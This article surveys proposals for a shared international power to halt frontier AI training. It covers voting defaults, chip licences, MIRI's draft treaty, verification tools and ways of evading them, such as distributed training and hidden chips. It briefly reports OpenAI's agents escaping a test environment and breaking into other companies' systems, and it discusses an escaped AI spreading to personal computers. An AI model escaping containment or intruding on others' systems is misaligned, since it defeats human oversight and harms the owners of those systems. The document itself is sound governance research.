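# Shared International Power to Halt Frontier AI Training: Treaties, Voting Rules and Jointly Held Off Switches

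## What a shared power to halt AI training involves

A shared power to halt AI training would let two or more states decide together whether developers may keep building the most powerful AI systems, and give those states a joint means of stopping the work. No such arrangement exists yet. Proposals include treaties under which governments vote on a halt, agreements that stop training when a particular event occurs, and AI chips that run only while several governments permit it. Academics and critics of the industry did most of the early campaigning. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary.

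### What a frontier training run needs

An AI model starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs fit the patterns in a huge body of data, which for a chatbot includes a significant share of all the text on the internet. Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations). A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model at or beyond the best existing capabilities. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent ones at around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Later runs of undisclosed size have probably passed it, since the computing power used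 to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the lower rate, a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 145 days on a hundred thousand H100s and about forty years on a thousand. A government that wants to prevent frontier training therefore has to find only the large clusters, not every chip in the world.

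How long it has to find them is less settled. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, enough to repeat a run of Grok 4's size in roughly ten days. Developers have mostly used such gains to train bigger models instead of shortening runs. Epoch AI finds that frontier training times have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and expects them to level off at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. A halt would therefore probably have months to take effect against the newest and largest run, but might have only days against one of last year's size.

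The data centres used for frontier training are easy to spot. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single training runs draw more than 100 megawatts, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits. The computing inside them is harder to observe. The final training run is the last step of a longer process, and Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release. A halt that covered only the final run would leave most of a laboratory's research computing unaffected.

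*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 workshop paper, names the usual three drivers of AI progress: computing power, data and algorithms. People can take data and algorithms across borders by emailing a dataset or remembering how an algorithm works. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates a 2024 argument that computing power is different because outsiders can detect it, sellers and states can deny it to particular buyers, anyone can count it, and a handful of firms control its production. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, three firms make most of the specialised memory, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

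This control is incomplete, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. China's Huawei also makes AI chips through a separate supply chain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) fairly objects that existing policies which rely on hardware controls tend to assume, without demonstrating it, that the controls are technically feasible.

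### Halting, slowing and withdrawing

Halting training means enforcing a stop, while slowing it means letting training continue under a limit, such as a cap on the size of runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats slowing and halting as mild and intense forms of the same restriction. They may well look alike in law, since a rule against runs above a certain number of FLOP (a compute threshold) could serve for either, but their effects differ. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute will not pause AI development even if it is set below the level in common use, because better data and algorithms will keep improving the models trained under it. A compute threshold can therefore halt every run above it and still only slow AI progress as a whole, which is why some proposals restrict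 research as well as training.

A halt to training differs from an order to withdraw a released model, which stops people from using that model but does not in itself prevent the developer from training the next one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers an agreement under which laboratories would have to stop frontier research but could keep serving existing models to customers. Such a halt would be cheaper than it may sound, at least at first, because a company could keep the revenue from its current products.

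The employees' statement of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for less than a halt. It called on the US government to support work with other countries on technical and institutional ways to "pace" automated AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, attributes its wide support partly to the use of "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and partly to its call to prepare the tools rather than use them now. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly separates having the capacity to halt from using it, and a state could sensibly want that capacity while hoping never to use it. The paper uses "Halt" for a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI and "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would make a moratorium possible on demand.

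### The four parts of a halting power

Any such machinery has to answer four practical questions, and most proposals are stronger on some than on others.

- **The trigger** is the event or measurement that starts a halt, or that obliges states to vote on one. It might be a planned run above a compute threshold, a failed safety test or a serious accident.
- **The decision rule** settles who must agree before training stops, and who must agree before it resumes.
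- **The means of stopping** turns a decision into idle machines. A government may order its own companies to stop, a utility may cut the power, or the chips may shut down by themselves when a permission expires.
- **The check** is how each state satisfies itself that the others have really stopped. Inspectors, satellite images and records kept by the chips are the main candidates.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) uses a coarser division into governance, enforcement and verification, and compares it to taxation. The tax code sets the rule, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors later look for evasion. If one part is missing, the others fail, because people ignore a rule that nobody enforces, enforcement without audits invites quiet evasion, and auditors without a clear rule have nothing to audit against. "Governance" here covers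 both the trigger and the decision rule. These need to be separate for a power that rival states hold jointly, because governments could agree on which events are dangerous and still disagree about who decides that one has occurred.

Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a compute threshold as the trigger. Outsiders can measure compute, and a threshold can trigger a halt before a dangerous model exists, whereas tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold covers fewer and fewer of the models it was meant to cover. The paper proposes that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly. That helps, but it also gives the panel much of the decision, and the states would have to agree on who sits on it.

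In June 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

### Two defaults, two vetoes

The decision rule implicitly sets what happens when the states fail to agree, and this default matters more than the number of votes required. Training may continue unless states vote to stop it, or it may stop unless they agree to let it continue.

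Suppose a company in state A is two months into a training run. State B's government thinks the resulting model will be dangerous and wants the run to stop, but A's government wants it to finish.

Suppose first that the two states have signed a treaty under which training continues unless both vote to halt it. B votes to halt, A votes against, and the run continues. A has used a *veto over halting*, one state's power to block a halt that others want, and this protects the developer. B may protest or impose sanctions, but the model will exist by the time these have any effect.

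Suppose instead that the company's chips need an operating licence, a signed permission that lasts two weeks, and that both governments must sign each renewal. If A signs but B does not, the chips stop when the two weeks end. B has used a *veto over running*, the power to stop training by refusing consent, against the developer. B did not have to win a vote, prove a breach or persuade anybody, and A must now persuade B to sign if it wants training to resume.

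| What A wants | What B wants | Training runs unless both vote to stop it | Training stops unless both agree to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Continue | Runs | Runs |
| Continue | Stop | Runs | Stops |
| Stop | Continue | Runs, unless A stops its own company | Stops |
| Stop | Stop | Stops | Stops |

The default makes no difference when the governments agree. It makes little difference in the third row, because A can normally order a company on its own territory to stop without asking B. It matters most in the second row, where a government wants to stop a run in another country. That situation is also the most likely source of a crisis.

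Finke describes the same contrast in the existing literature. Some authors imagine an ordinary treaty, where a violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. Others imagine that signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke calls the second more favourable but plans for the first, in which a state's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation.

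The default also determines what happens when nobody makes a decision, whether because a war breaks out, a government collapses or diplomats stop responding. Training continues under the first rule, while under the second the licences expire. Expiry will appeal to someone whose greatest fear is an unsafe model, but not to someone who fears losing hospitals, banks or armed forces that depend on the same chips.

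The legal default can differ from the physical one. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, prohibits large-scale training outright, so the legal default for the largest runs is that they are stopped. A government could defy a purely legal ban by letting its companies carry on, but to defy a chip licence it would have to defeat the hardware. The default can also change once a halt is in place. If the halt has no end date and can be lifted only with everyone's consent, any one state can veto the resumption of training, even if it could not have imposed the halt alone.

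With more than two states, the second default need not give every government a veto. Designers can require signatures from any *k* of *n* keyholders, the governments or bodies whose signatures count. Stopping the chips then takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. With five keyholders, that means one refusal if all five must sign, or three if any three signatures are enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers both unanimous approval and supermajorities for the rules that would govern such chips. Setting *k* below *n* prevents a single hostile government from stopping developers, but it also prevents a single government from halting training it fears is dangerous.

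### Why share the power, and why refuse

The usual argument for sharing the power to halt training is that nobody will stop alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem in terms of game theory. Suppose each of two rivals would most like to continue while the other stops, would next prefer that both stop, then that both continue, and would least like to stop alone. Each does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue, even though both would have preferred a joint stop. A shared power offers a way out because it makes each side's stop depend on the other's. Anthropic describes its own position similarly. It says a pause by one laboratory would change who leads and not much else, but it expects that it would slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

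The argument depends on that order of preferences. A government that expects to win the race and values winning above safety may prefer that both continue, which leaves no bargain to strike. A government convinced that the next model would be a catastrophe for its citizens would stop regardless of what its rival did. Short unilateral pauses happen. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company paused training in 2026 after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems.

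*America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, questions whether a halt needs other countries, on the grounds that only the United States can produce a frontier model. The hardware gap lends this some support, since Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. But Finke puts Chinese models only around seven months behind American ones. On that figure, the United States could perhaps stop alone for a few months without losing its lead, but a halt long enough to solve hard safety problems would probably need China's participation.

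The arguments against sharing the power are the loss of sovereignty and the fear of cheating. A state that accepts a foreign veto over running lets another government decide whether its most valuable industry operates, and that government may refuse for reasons other than safety. B might withhold its signature to catch up commercially or to extract a trade concession. Aarne and Petrie also worry that a bloc that designed the hardware licensing mechanism could plant flaws in it and later use them to restrict a rival's chips in unexpected ways. Even a state that begins in good faith may change its mind about the risks, and Finke expects such changes to come faster in AI than in most areas of policy. An agreement that doesn't allow for them is more likely to be violated.

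Anthropic warns that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that developers would be strongly tempted to cheat, since one that secretly kept training during a pause could come out ahead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more hopefully that on-site inspectors with access to hardware and staff could make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. Both can be right, because inspectors can watch only the data centres they know about. Epoch AI's public tracking covers an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, at 86 sites. Intelligence agencies presumably see more, but a government would want to know how much more before deciding whether to switch off its own machines.

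## The MIRI draft agreement: a halt run by the United States and China

One of the most detailed plans for a shared halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that believes superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues on its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which they have since revised. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons and precedents for each. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will to adopt it does not exist, and wrote it to give leaders a starting text if they come to want a halt.

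Article I commits members to prevent artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No regulator could safely test for that ability, so the draft limits the computing power, chips and research that lead towards it. It also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the other members don't have to prove intent.

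### Limits on training, chips and research

Article IV obliges members to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may go ahead under supervision, and smaller ones need no permission. The developer of a supervised run must submit its code, data and planned number of FLOP beforehand, and may use only techniques on an approved list. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Governments cannot stop people from using the many models that are already public, but they can try to prevent anyone from making them much stronger.

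These limits are well below the present frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They use training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities, which nobody can reliably predict before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that current models are already strong and that algorithms will improve before any agreement takes effect. Frontier training becomes illegal on the day the agreement enters into force, without any further trigger.

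Article V requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, to be housed at a site that its government has declared and that inspectors can access. Owners keep their chips and can go on running existing models. The figure of 16 follows from the thresholds, since 16 H100s working efficiently need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Governments get 120 days to find, register and move every such cluster. That looks optimistic, because the draft's appendix allows two years for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories and requires any factory that inspectors cannot monitor to stop making AI chips.

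Once the chips have been found, Article VII provides several ways to check what they are doing. These include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared computations to check that operators reported them honestly. The article also allows for chips that the agreement's governing council could disable remotely. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

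Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Medical, scientific and industrial applications remain legal. Under Article IX, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, while each member punishes offenders under its own law. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Article X offers whistleblowers asylum. The research restrictions are still probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because three people working on a new idea may leave no evidence for inspectors to find.

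A state that breaks the rules first faces closer monitoring, surrender of hardware and sanctions. Article XII also allows any member to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, if there is credible evidence that someone is moving towards superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware, and the other members promise not to retaliate. A state that withdraws must give twelve months' notice and hand over or destroy its covered chips and chipmaking equipment, and Article XII still applies to it afterwards.

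### Who decides

An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General does the daily work, and each Council member can veto the body's decisions. The effect of a veto varies considerably by decision.

The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP stays in force without a vote. The Technical Body may exempt particular runs, such as safety evaluations or medical systems, but the United States and China can each veto an exemption or refuse to raise the threshold, so either can block frontier training indefinitely. Either can also block a supervised run, because inspectors from both countries must approve it in writing before training starts. This rule applies in every member state, so an American inspector could stop a French company's medium-sized run without giving a reason that France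 accepts.

The Technical Body can order a pause in a supervised run if monitoring finds worrying abilities, but either Council member can veto the body's decisions, which seem to include pause orders. On a plain reading, one government could therefore keep a run going after an alarm, even though starting a run of this size requires both to agree. This may be unintended, and a sentence excluding pause orders from the veto would fix it.

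Inspections are a more serious problem because a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the Council's consensus. Nothing in the text stops a suspected state from voting on its own case, so China or the United States could block a visit to a site on its own territory. The draft compensates by having both countries run their own verification through their intelligence services, and by requiring the Technical Body to pass them everything it learns. Protective Actions also need no prior vote. Between the two founders, the agreement therefore depends mostly on espionage and the threat of retaliation, much as nuclear deterrence does, while the formal procedures would mainly restrain other countries.

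If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of clusters that governments must declare, or the boundaries of restricted research. MIRI describes these changes as lasting thirty days unless the Council objects. To stay in force longer, they need the approval of both governments.

Other states join as members without a vote on these decisions. They can request inspections, propose amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. The Council may invite some of them into its discussions or give them seats, though each new seat would add another veto. Their main reason to join is access to AI chips, which members may buy and run under supervision and which the coalition tries to deny to everyone else. MIRI also proposes technical help for poorer countries and bans on importing AI services from non-members.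 Taiwan, where most of the chips are made, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but has an arrangement that lets international inspectors into its nuclear plants, and it could make a similar one for AI.

### The earlier draft

MIRI had first proposed a much less exclusive body in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. That draft's limits on training and chips are nearly the same as the later agreement's, but its voting rules are very different.

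| Decision | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council membership | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Challenge inspection | Majority of the council | Consensus |
| Exemption from the training ban | Two thirds of the council | Technical Body, subject to each Council member's veto |
| Lasting change to a threshold | Majority of those present and voting | Consensus |
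| Amendment of the main text | No member state votes against or, if the council recommends it, none rejects it within 90 days | Consensus of the Council |
| No reply to a request for a supervised run | Counts as approval after 30 days, unless the agency asks for longer | The run cannot start |

Under the earlier rules, ten states could exempt a run above 10^24 FLOP even if the United States and China both voted against the exemption. Changing a threshold would take only six votes if ten members, the quorum, attended and all voted. Neither power alone could block an inspection of its own territory, which is the clearest advantage of the earlier version and also a good reason for either power to refuse to sign.

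The later draft gives up that advantage to make the agreement more acceptable to the United States and China, the two governments it needs. Scher and colleagues say that limiting the number of states whose consent is needed also keeps the rules flexible, but that is true only while the two governments are willing to talk to each other. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, a council of two probably could not agree to revise a threshold, though a council of fifteen might.

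As the table's last row shows, the earlier draft normally lets a supervised run proceed when officials fail to answer, while the later draft stops it.

### A run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, from discovery to halt

Suppose a company in a member state without a Council seat fills an undeclared warehouse with 1,000 H100s and starts a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is three times the limit and about the size of the run that produced DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. The run would take 35 days at the speeds the draft assumes. Satellites might miss a site this small, and it would hardly stand out in electricity records, so chip sales records, smuggling investigations and people who work there are more likely to reveal it.

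If the state's own government finds the run first, it must halt the run and report it to the Technical Body, with no vote needed. Training may resume only with the body's approval. Because the run is above the limit, approval would require an exemption, which the United States or China could veto.

Suppose instead that an engineer alerts the Technical Body on day 10. The run has used about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, still below the absolute limit, but the company has been in breach from the start because it declared neither the cluster nor the run. The body passes the report to Washington and Beijing, and a member requests a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees within a day, the host state then has 24 hours to open the site, while officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Inspectors acceptable to both the host and the requesting state could be inside on day 12, around the time the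 run crosses 10^24 FLOP. If the member first asks the host for an explanation, as Article XI allows, the host has five days to reply, and inspectors would arrive around day 17, with half the run still to go.

The host government must then order the power shut off, and the chips either go to a declared site or leave the company's possession. If the host refuses, the Council can call for sanctions, and individual members can act under Article XII. Article XI lets the Council take hardware but has no specific provision for the half-trained model's weights, the numbers that training has produced, which would fit on a portable drive.

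The timetable is fast enough because the cluster is small. With 10,000 H100s, the same run would take three and a half days, less than the time allowed for a letter of explanation. To address this, the draft would put clusters of that size under watch on the first day of the agreement, when satellites and power records can help to find them. Halting a large run therefore depends much more on finding the chips in advance than on voting quickly afterwards.

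If the warehouse were in the United States or China, the inspection would need the consent of the state that was hiding it.

### What a halt needs technically

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists measures that a halt might use and rates how ready each one was in July 2025. "High" means that no technical hurdle remains, "medium" means that real-world use needs significant effort, and "low" means that no working prototype exists.

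| Step | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Trace chips through makers and distributors | High |
| Gather chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Inspect and continuously monitor those data centres | High |
| Restrict computing from outside the chip, for instance with kill switches or limits on the links between chips | High |
| Restrict computing through functions built into the chip | Low |
| Confirm that a chip factory has shut down | High |
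| Define and ban dangerous lines of research | Medium |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

Governments could already switch off a data centre and station inspectors there to make sure it stayed off. Most of the measures that would stop training but allow other uses are not ready. It is much harder to let a data centre keep serving a chatbot to millions of people while proving to a rival government that it isn't also training a successor. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing on-chip monitoring that would hold up against a capable state. Until then, governments would have to either keep inspectors on site or shut the machines down.

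*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests stopgaps for data centres that keep running existing models. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes so that a developer cannot save the progress of a secret training run. Another is to make the chips account for more than 95% of their computation. According to the essay, any one such measure would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms. Its guess is that developers would need at least a year to find a way round it, unless AI sped up the research. That might be enough time to install something better, but the guess depends on how clever an adversary will be.

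Barnett and colleagues also describe a simpler halt, a worldwide stop to the production of AI chips. Chip factories are few, enormous and fragile, so rivals could check from outside that they had closed and would not need to inspect data centres. But all existing chips would keep working. That matters more now than it did in July 2025, when Barnett and colleagues expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years.

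In an emergency, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, shutting down data centres would be fairly straightforward. If copies of the AI had spread to personal computers, the paper lists shutting down parts of the electricity grid among its last resorts, but leaves open whether anything would work.

### Better algorithms, scattered training and hidden chips

Algorithmic progress is the most predictable threat to the thresholds. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, developers could match a model of Grok 4's size with a legal run of 10^24 FLOP in a little under six years. More recent estimates reach sixtyfold a year, which would shorten this to about eighteen months. Progress can also jump suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed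 about sevenfold by itself.

They reply that this is why the draft restricts research, and why the Technical Body tests supervised models and can lower the thresholds. Each reduction makes enforcement harder, though, because smaller illegal runs need smaller clusters, which are harder to find. One reader of MIRI's explanation of the thresholds noted that if 10^20 FLOP were enough for superintelligence, a single H100 could do the training in little more than a day. Enforcement would then be hopeless, so the reader argued for plans that do not depend on it. No version of the MIRI draft would work in that case, because the draft relies on superintelligence needing much more compute and on a research ban keeping the requirement high.

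Distributed training is instead a way around the rule on clusters. Training ordinarily uses thousands of chips in one building that exchange data constantly, but in distributed training, separate sites each work on a copy of the model and combine their results from time to time. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Google already train across several data centres. Small groups can do it too. *ImportAI 449* describes Covenant 72B, a language model trained by about twenty separate participants with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips each. Eight B200s equal roughly 18 H100s, so each participant was just over the draft's limit and would have been under it with one chip fewer.

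Splitting a cluster across sites would still be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but it would be hard to detect. Sixteen H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year, so if slow connections did not reduce efficiency, six hidden sites of that size could complete the 3 × 10^24 run in that time. A run of Grok 4's size would need about a thousand sites and $500 million of chips at 2025 prices, which a state could afford but might struggle to conceal. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines this weakness. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends tracking chips, tracing payments, encouraging whistleblowers and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters as well as their speed.

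Training methods that need less communication between chips also threaten verification inside declared sites. Inspectors could slow the links between chips to prevent training, assuming that training needs fast links and running a finished model does not. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* warns that these methods undermine that assumption.

The agreement would also have to deal with undeclared chips, such as those already smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unwatched chips, not their share of the total, so they reject waiting for new, tracked chips to outnumber old ones. They would instead cross-check sales records, interview the technicians who build data centres and visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. These methods should work fairly well against companies, but less well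 against a government hiding its own programme. Article VII makes hiding one easier by allowing lighter physical inspection of sensitive military and intelligence sites, where a secret programme would most likely be. Perhaps neither power would sign without such a clause.

A state that never joins is a related problem. MIRI replies that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly the whole chip supply, and that outsiders' existing chips would wear out. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can punish states that seek forbidden technology. North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. By the draft's own standard, even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many, so a success rate like that of nuclear non-proliferation would not be good enough.

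### The missing exit

Other critics share MIRI's fears but want development to continue under tight control. They object that the draft has no exit plan. They think governments should keep building stronger models as long as humans can control them, and use those models to speed up safety research. A long halt gives up that help and may collapse before the research is finished.

Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level systems might be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and that systems strong enough to solve the problem might already be too dangerous to build, so relying on them would risk everyone's lives. They plan for a halt of decades because nobody knows how long the work will take, though leaders could end it sooner. Possible conditions for lifting the halt include years of proven success in safety research, expert agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, strong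 controls on misuse, and a single internationally monitored project to build superintelligence.

These conditions at least outline an exit, so the charge goes too far. But they appear only in the commentary. The articles make the agreement permanent, and either Council member could veto any relaxation regardless of the evidence.

### The closing window

Barnett and his coauthors believed in 2025 that the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett (2026) asks how long such a regime would remain possible and identifies fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers four of them reversible, such as a refusal to accept inspectors, and six difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places where nobody tracks them. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse.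 Two are advances in knowledge (better algorithms and entirely new ways of building AI), and three involve the creation or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

Once such a model exists, a halt to training comes too late. A developer may need 100,000 chips to train it, but a few chips can run it, so inspectors would have to watch small clusters all over the world. If the model were deleted, there is no known way to prove to another government that every copy is gone, since training scatters copies of the weights across many machines and the weights of even the largest public models take up only about a terabyte.

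Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes one that could do little harm itself but could substantially help to build one that would, and he points out that AI companies are racing to automate AI research. This matters for the MIRI draft, which lets existing models keep running on the grounds that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves. If that had changed by the time governments signed, they would have to police how people use AI as well as how companies train it, and policing use would rely on the least mature tools in the table above.

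He does not claim to know when the window will close, and he doubts that anyone will recognise the moment. He concludes that governments should act early, which his institute has long wanted. A sceptic could answer that an invisible deadline can justify almost any haste. His immediate requests are modest. He wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places, pay for monitoring technology, require AI companies to report what their models can do, and begin exchanging such information with rivals. He also suggests steering small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres where inspectors could find it. None of these measures would stop a training run, and a government that doubts the danger could adopt most of them for ordinary security reasons.

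## Other treaty drafts and who may order a pause in each

Under MIRI's draft, two governments together control nearly every decision. Four other designs, written between 2023 and 2025, also give someone the means to stop frontier training, but none has a voting rule for using it. These designs focus mostly on the compute limit, and there is little agreement on where to set it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares recent proposals and finds that the threshold for regulation ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

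### The compute cap treaty of 2023

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted one of the earliest full texts, which Scholefield and colleagues also credit to Akash Wasil. It bans building, possessing or using AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for military or civilian purposes, and requires governments to regulate those above 10^21. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and that of GPT-2, a 2019 model, at 2 × 10^21. The treaty would therefore have banned GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and required governments to regulate even GPT-2.

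Nobody has to order a halt under these rules, because the ban is standing law and each government enforces it at home. Governments must also write emergency plans for stopping a run before it crosses the limit or immediately afterwards, and test them regularly. The three later designs don't include such tests, which is a weakness, because a government that has never practised stopping a large run may not know how long it takes.

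If a government suspects that someone is building a highly dangerous system, it reports the case to the UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto a resolution there, so either could protect its own companies from a collective response.

The power to change the limits is less clear. One article has the member states review them every year in Geneva, while another makes an international agency responsible for adjusting them. Neither article has a voting rule, and the members only promise to negotiate the agency's creation. Once created, the agency could lift the ban on "compelling evidence" that human-level AI and superintelligence could be built and deployed safely. It would also research how to control such systems, so it might end up judging evidence from its own research.

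Miotti's treaty would enter into force after only two countries had ratified it, even if neither had an AI industry. A country could leave with six months' notice, half of what MIRI asks for. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) instead proposes a treaty that every UN member must sign, so any one of 193 governments could hold up the treaty. It would create an agency that must approve large training runs.

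MIRI's draft keeps the ban at 10^24 FLOP, but its lower limit of 10^21 FLOP is now too low. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about a month, so regulators would have to supervise anyone who ran one for that long.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty: safety institutes as judges

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a late 2024 article by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, describes a treaty meant to impose little burden until the danger is near. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would decide when that point had come. The article favors them because they know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of the private laboratories.

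It is easier to persuade governments to accept this than an immediate ban, because a government that doubts the danger gives up very little by signing. One reader complained that it amounted to a "race to the brink" in the hope of being able to stop there.

Scholefield and colleagues developed the idea into a fuller set of provisions in March 2025. The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it as needed, though the paper does not propose a number. For models above the threshold, public auditors would examine each model's inner workings at intervals during training, and accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Unlike several rival plans, it makes no exception allowing an international laboratory to build models that nobody else may.

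The paper's abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but the provisions are weaker. If the institutes determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the member states "should ensure" that its development stops, and the states bear the final responsibility for enforcement.

The provisions also mix two standards of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the duty to pause arises only when they determine that it does. An institute that can reach neither conclusion has no clear instruction, and with present testing methods that could easily be the usual result.

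Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge the limits of those methods. Small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and the UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Evaluations cannot easily prove that a system is dangerous either. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests working backwards from results that would persuade a policymaker to stop training, such as those of a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon.

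*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggests that developers could continue if they showed that the risk of losing control of their model was below, say, 0.002% a year, which the article gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite a different nuclear figure, an American goal of less than 0.01% a year for damage to a reactor's core. Current tests probably could not distinguish either number from one a hundred times larger. The limit also applies to each model separately, so fifty models, each just under 0.002%, would together carry a risk of nearly 0.1% a year if their risks were independent.

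The draft also does not specify how many institutes must agree. Suppose the American institute clears an American model and the British institute finds it unacceptable. If one adverse finding is enough to stop the model, every member with an institute can veto running it. If a majority decides, foreign officials could stop an American company over the objections of its own government's experts. If only the home institute's view counts, the members do not share the power to stop the model.

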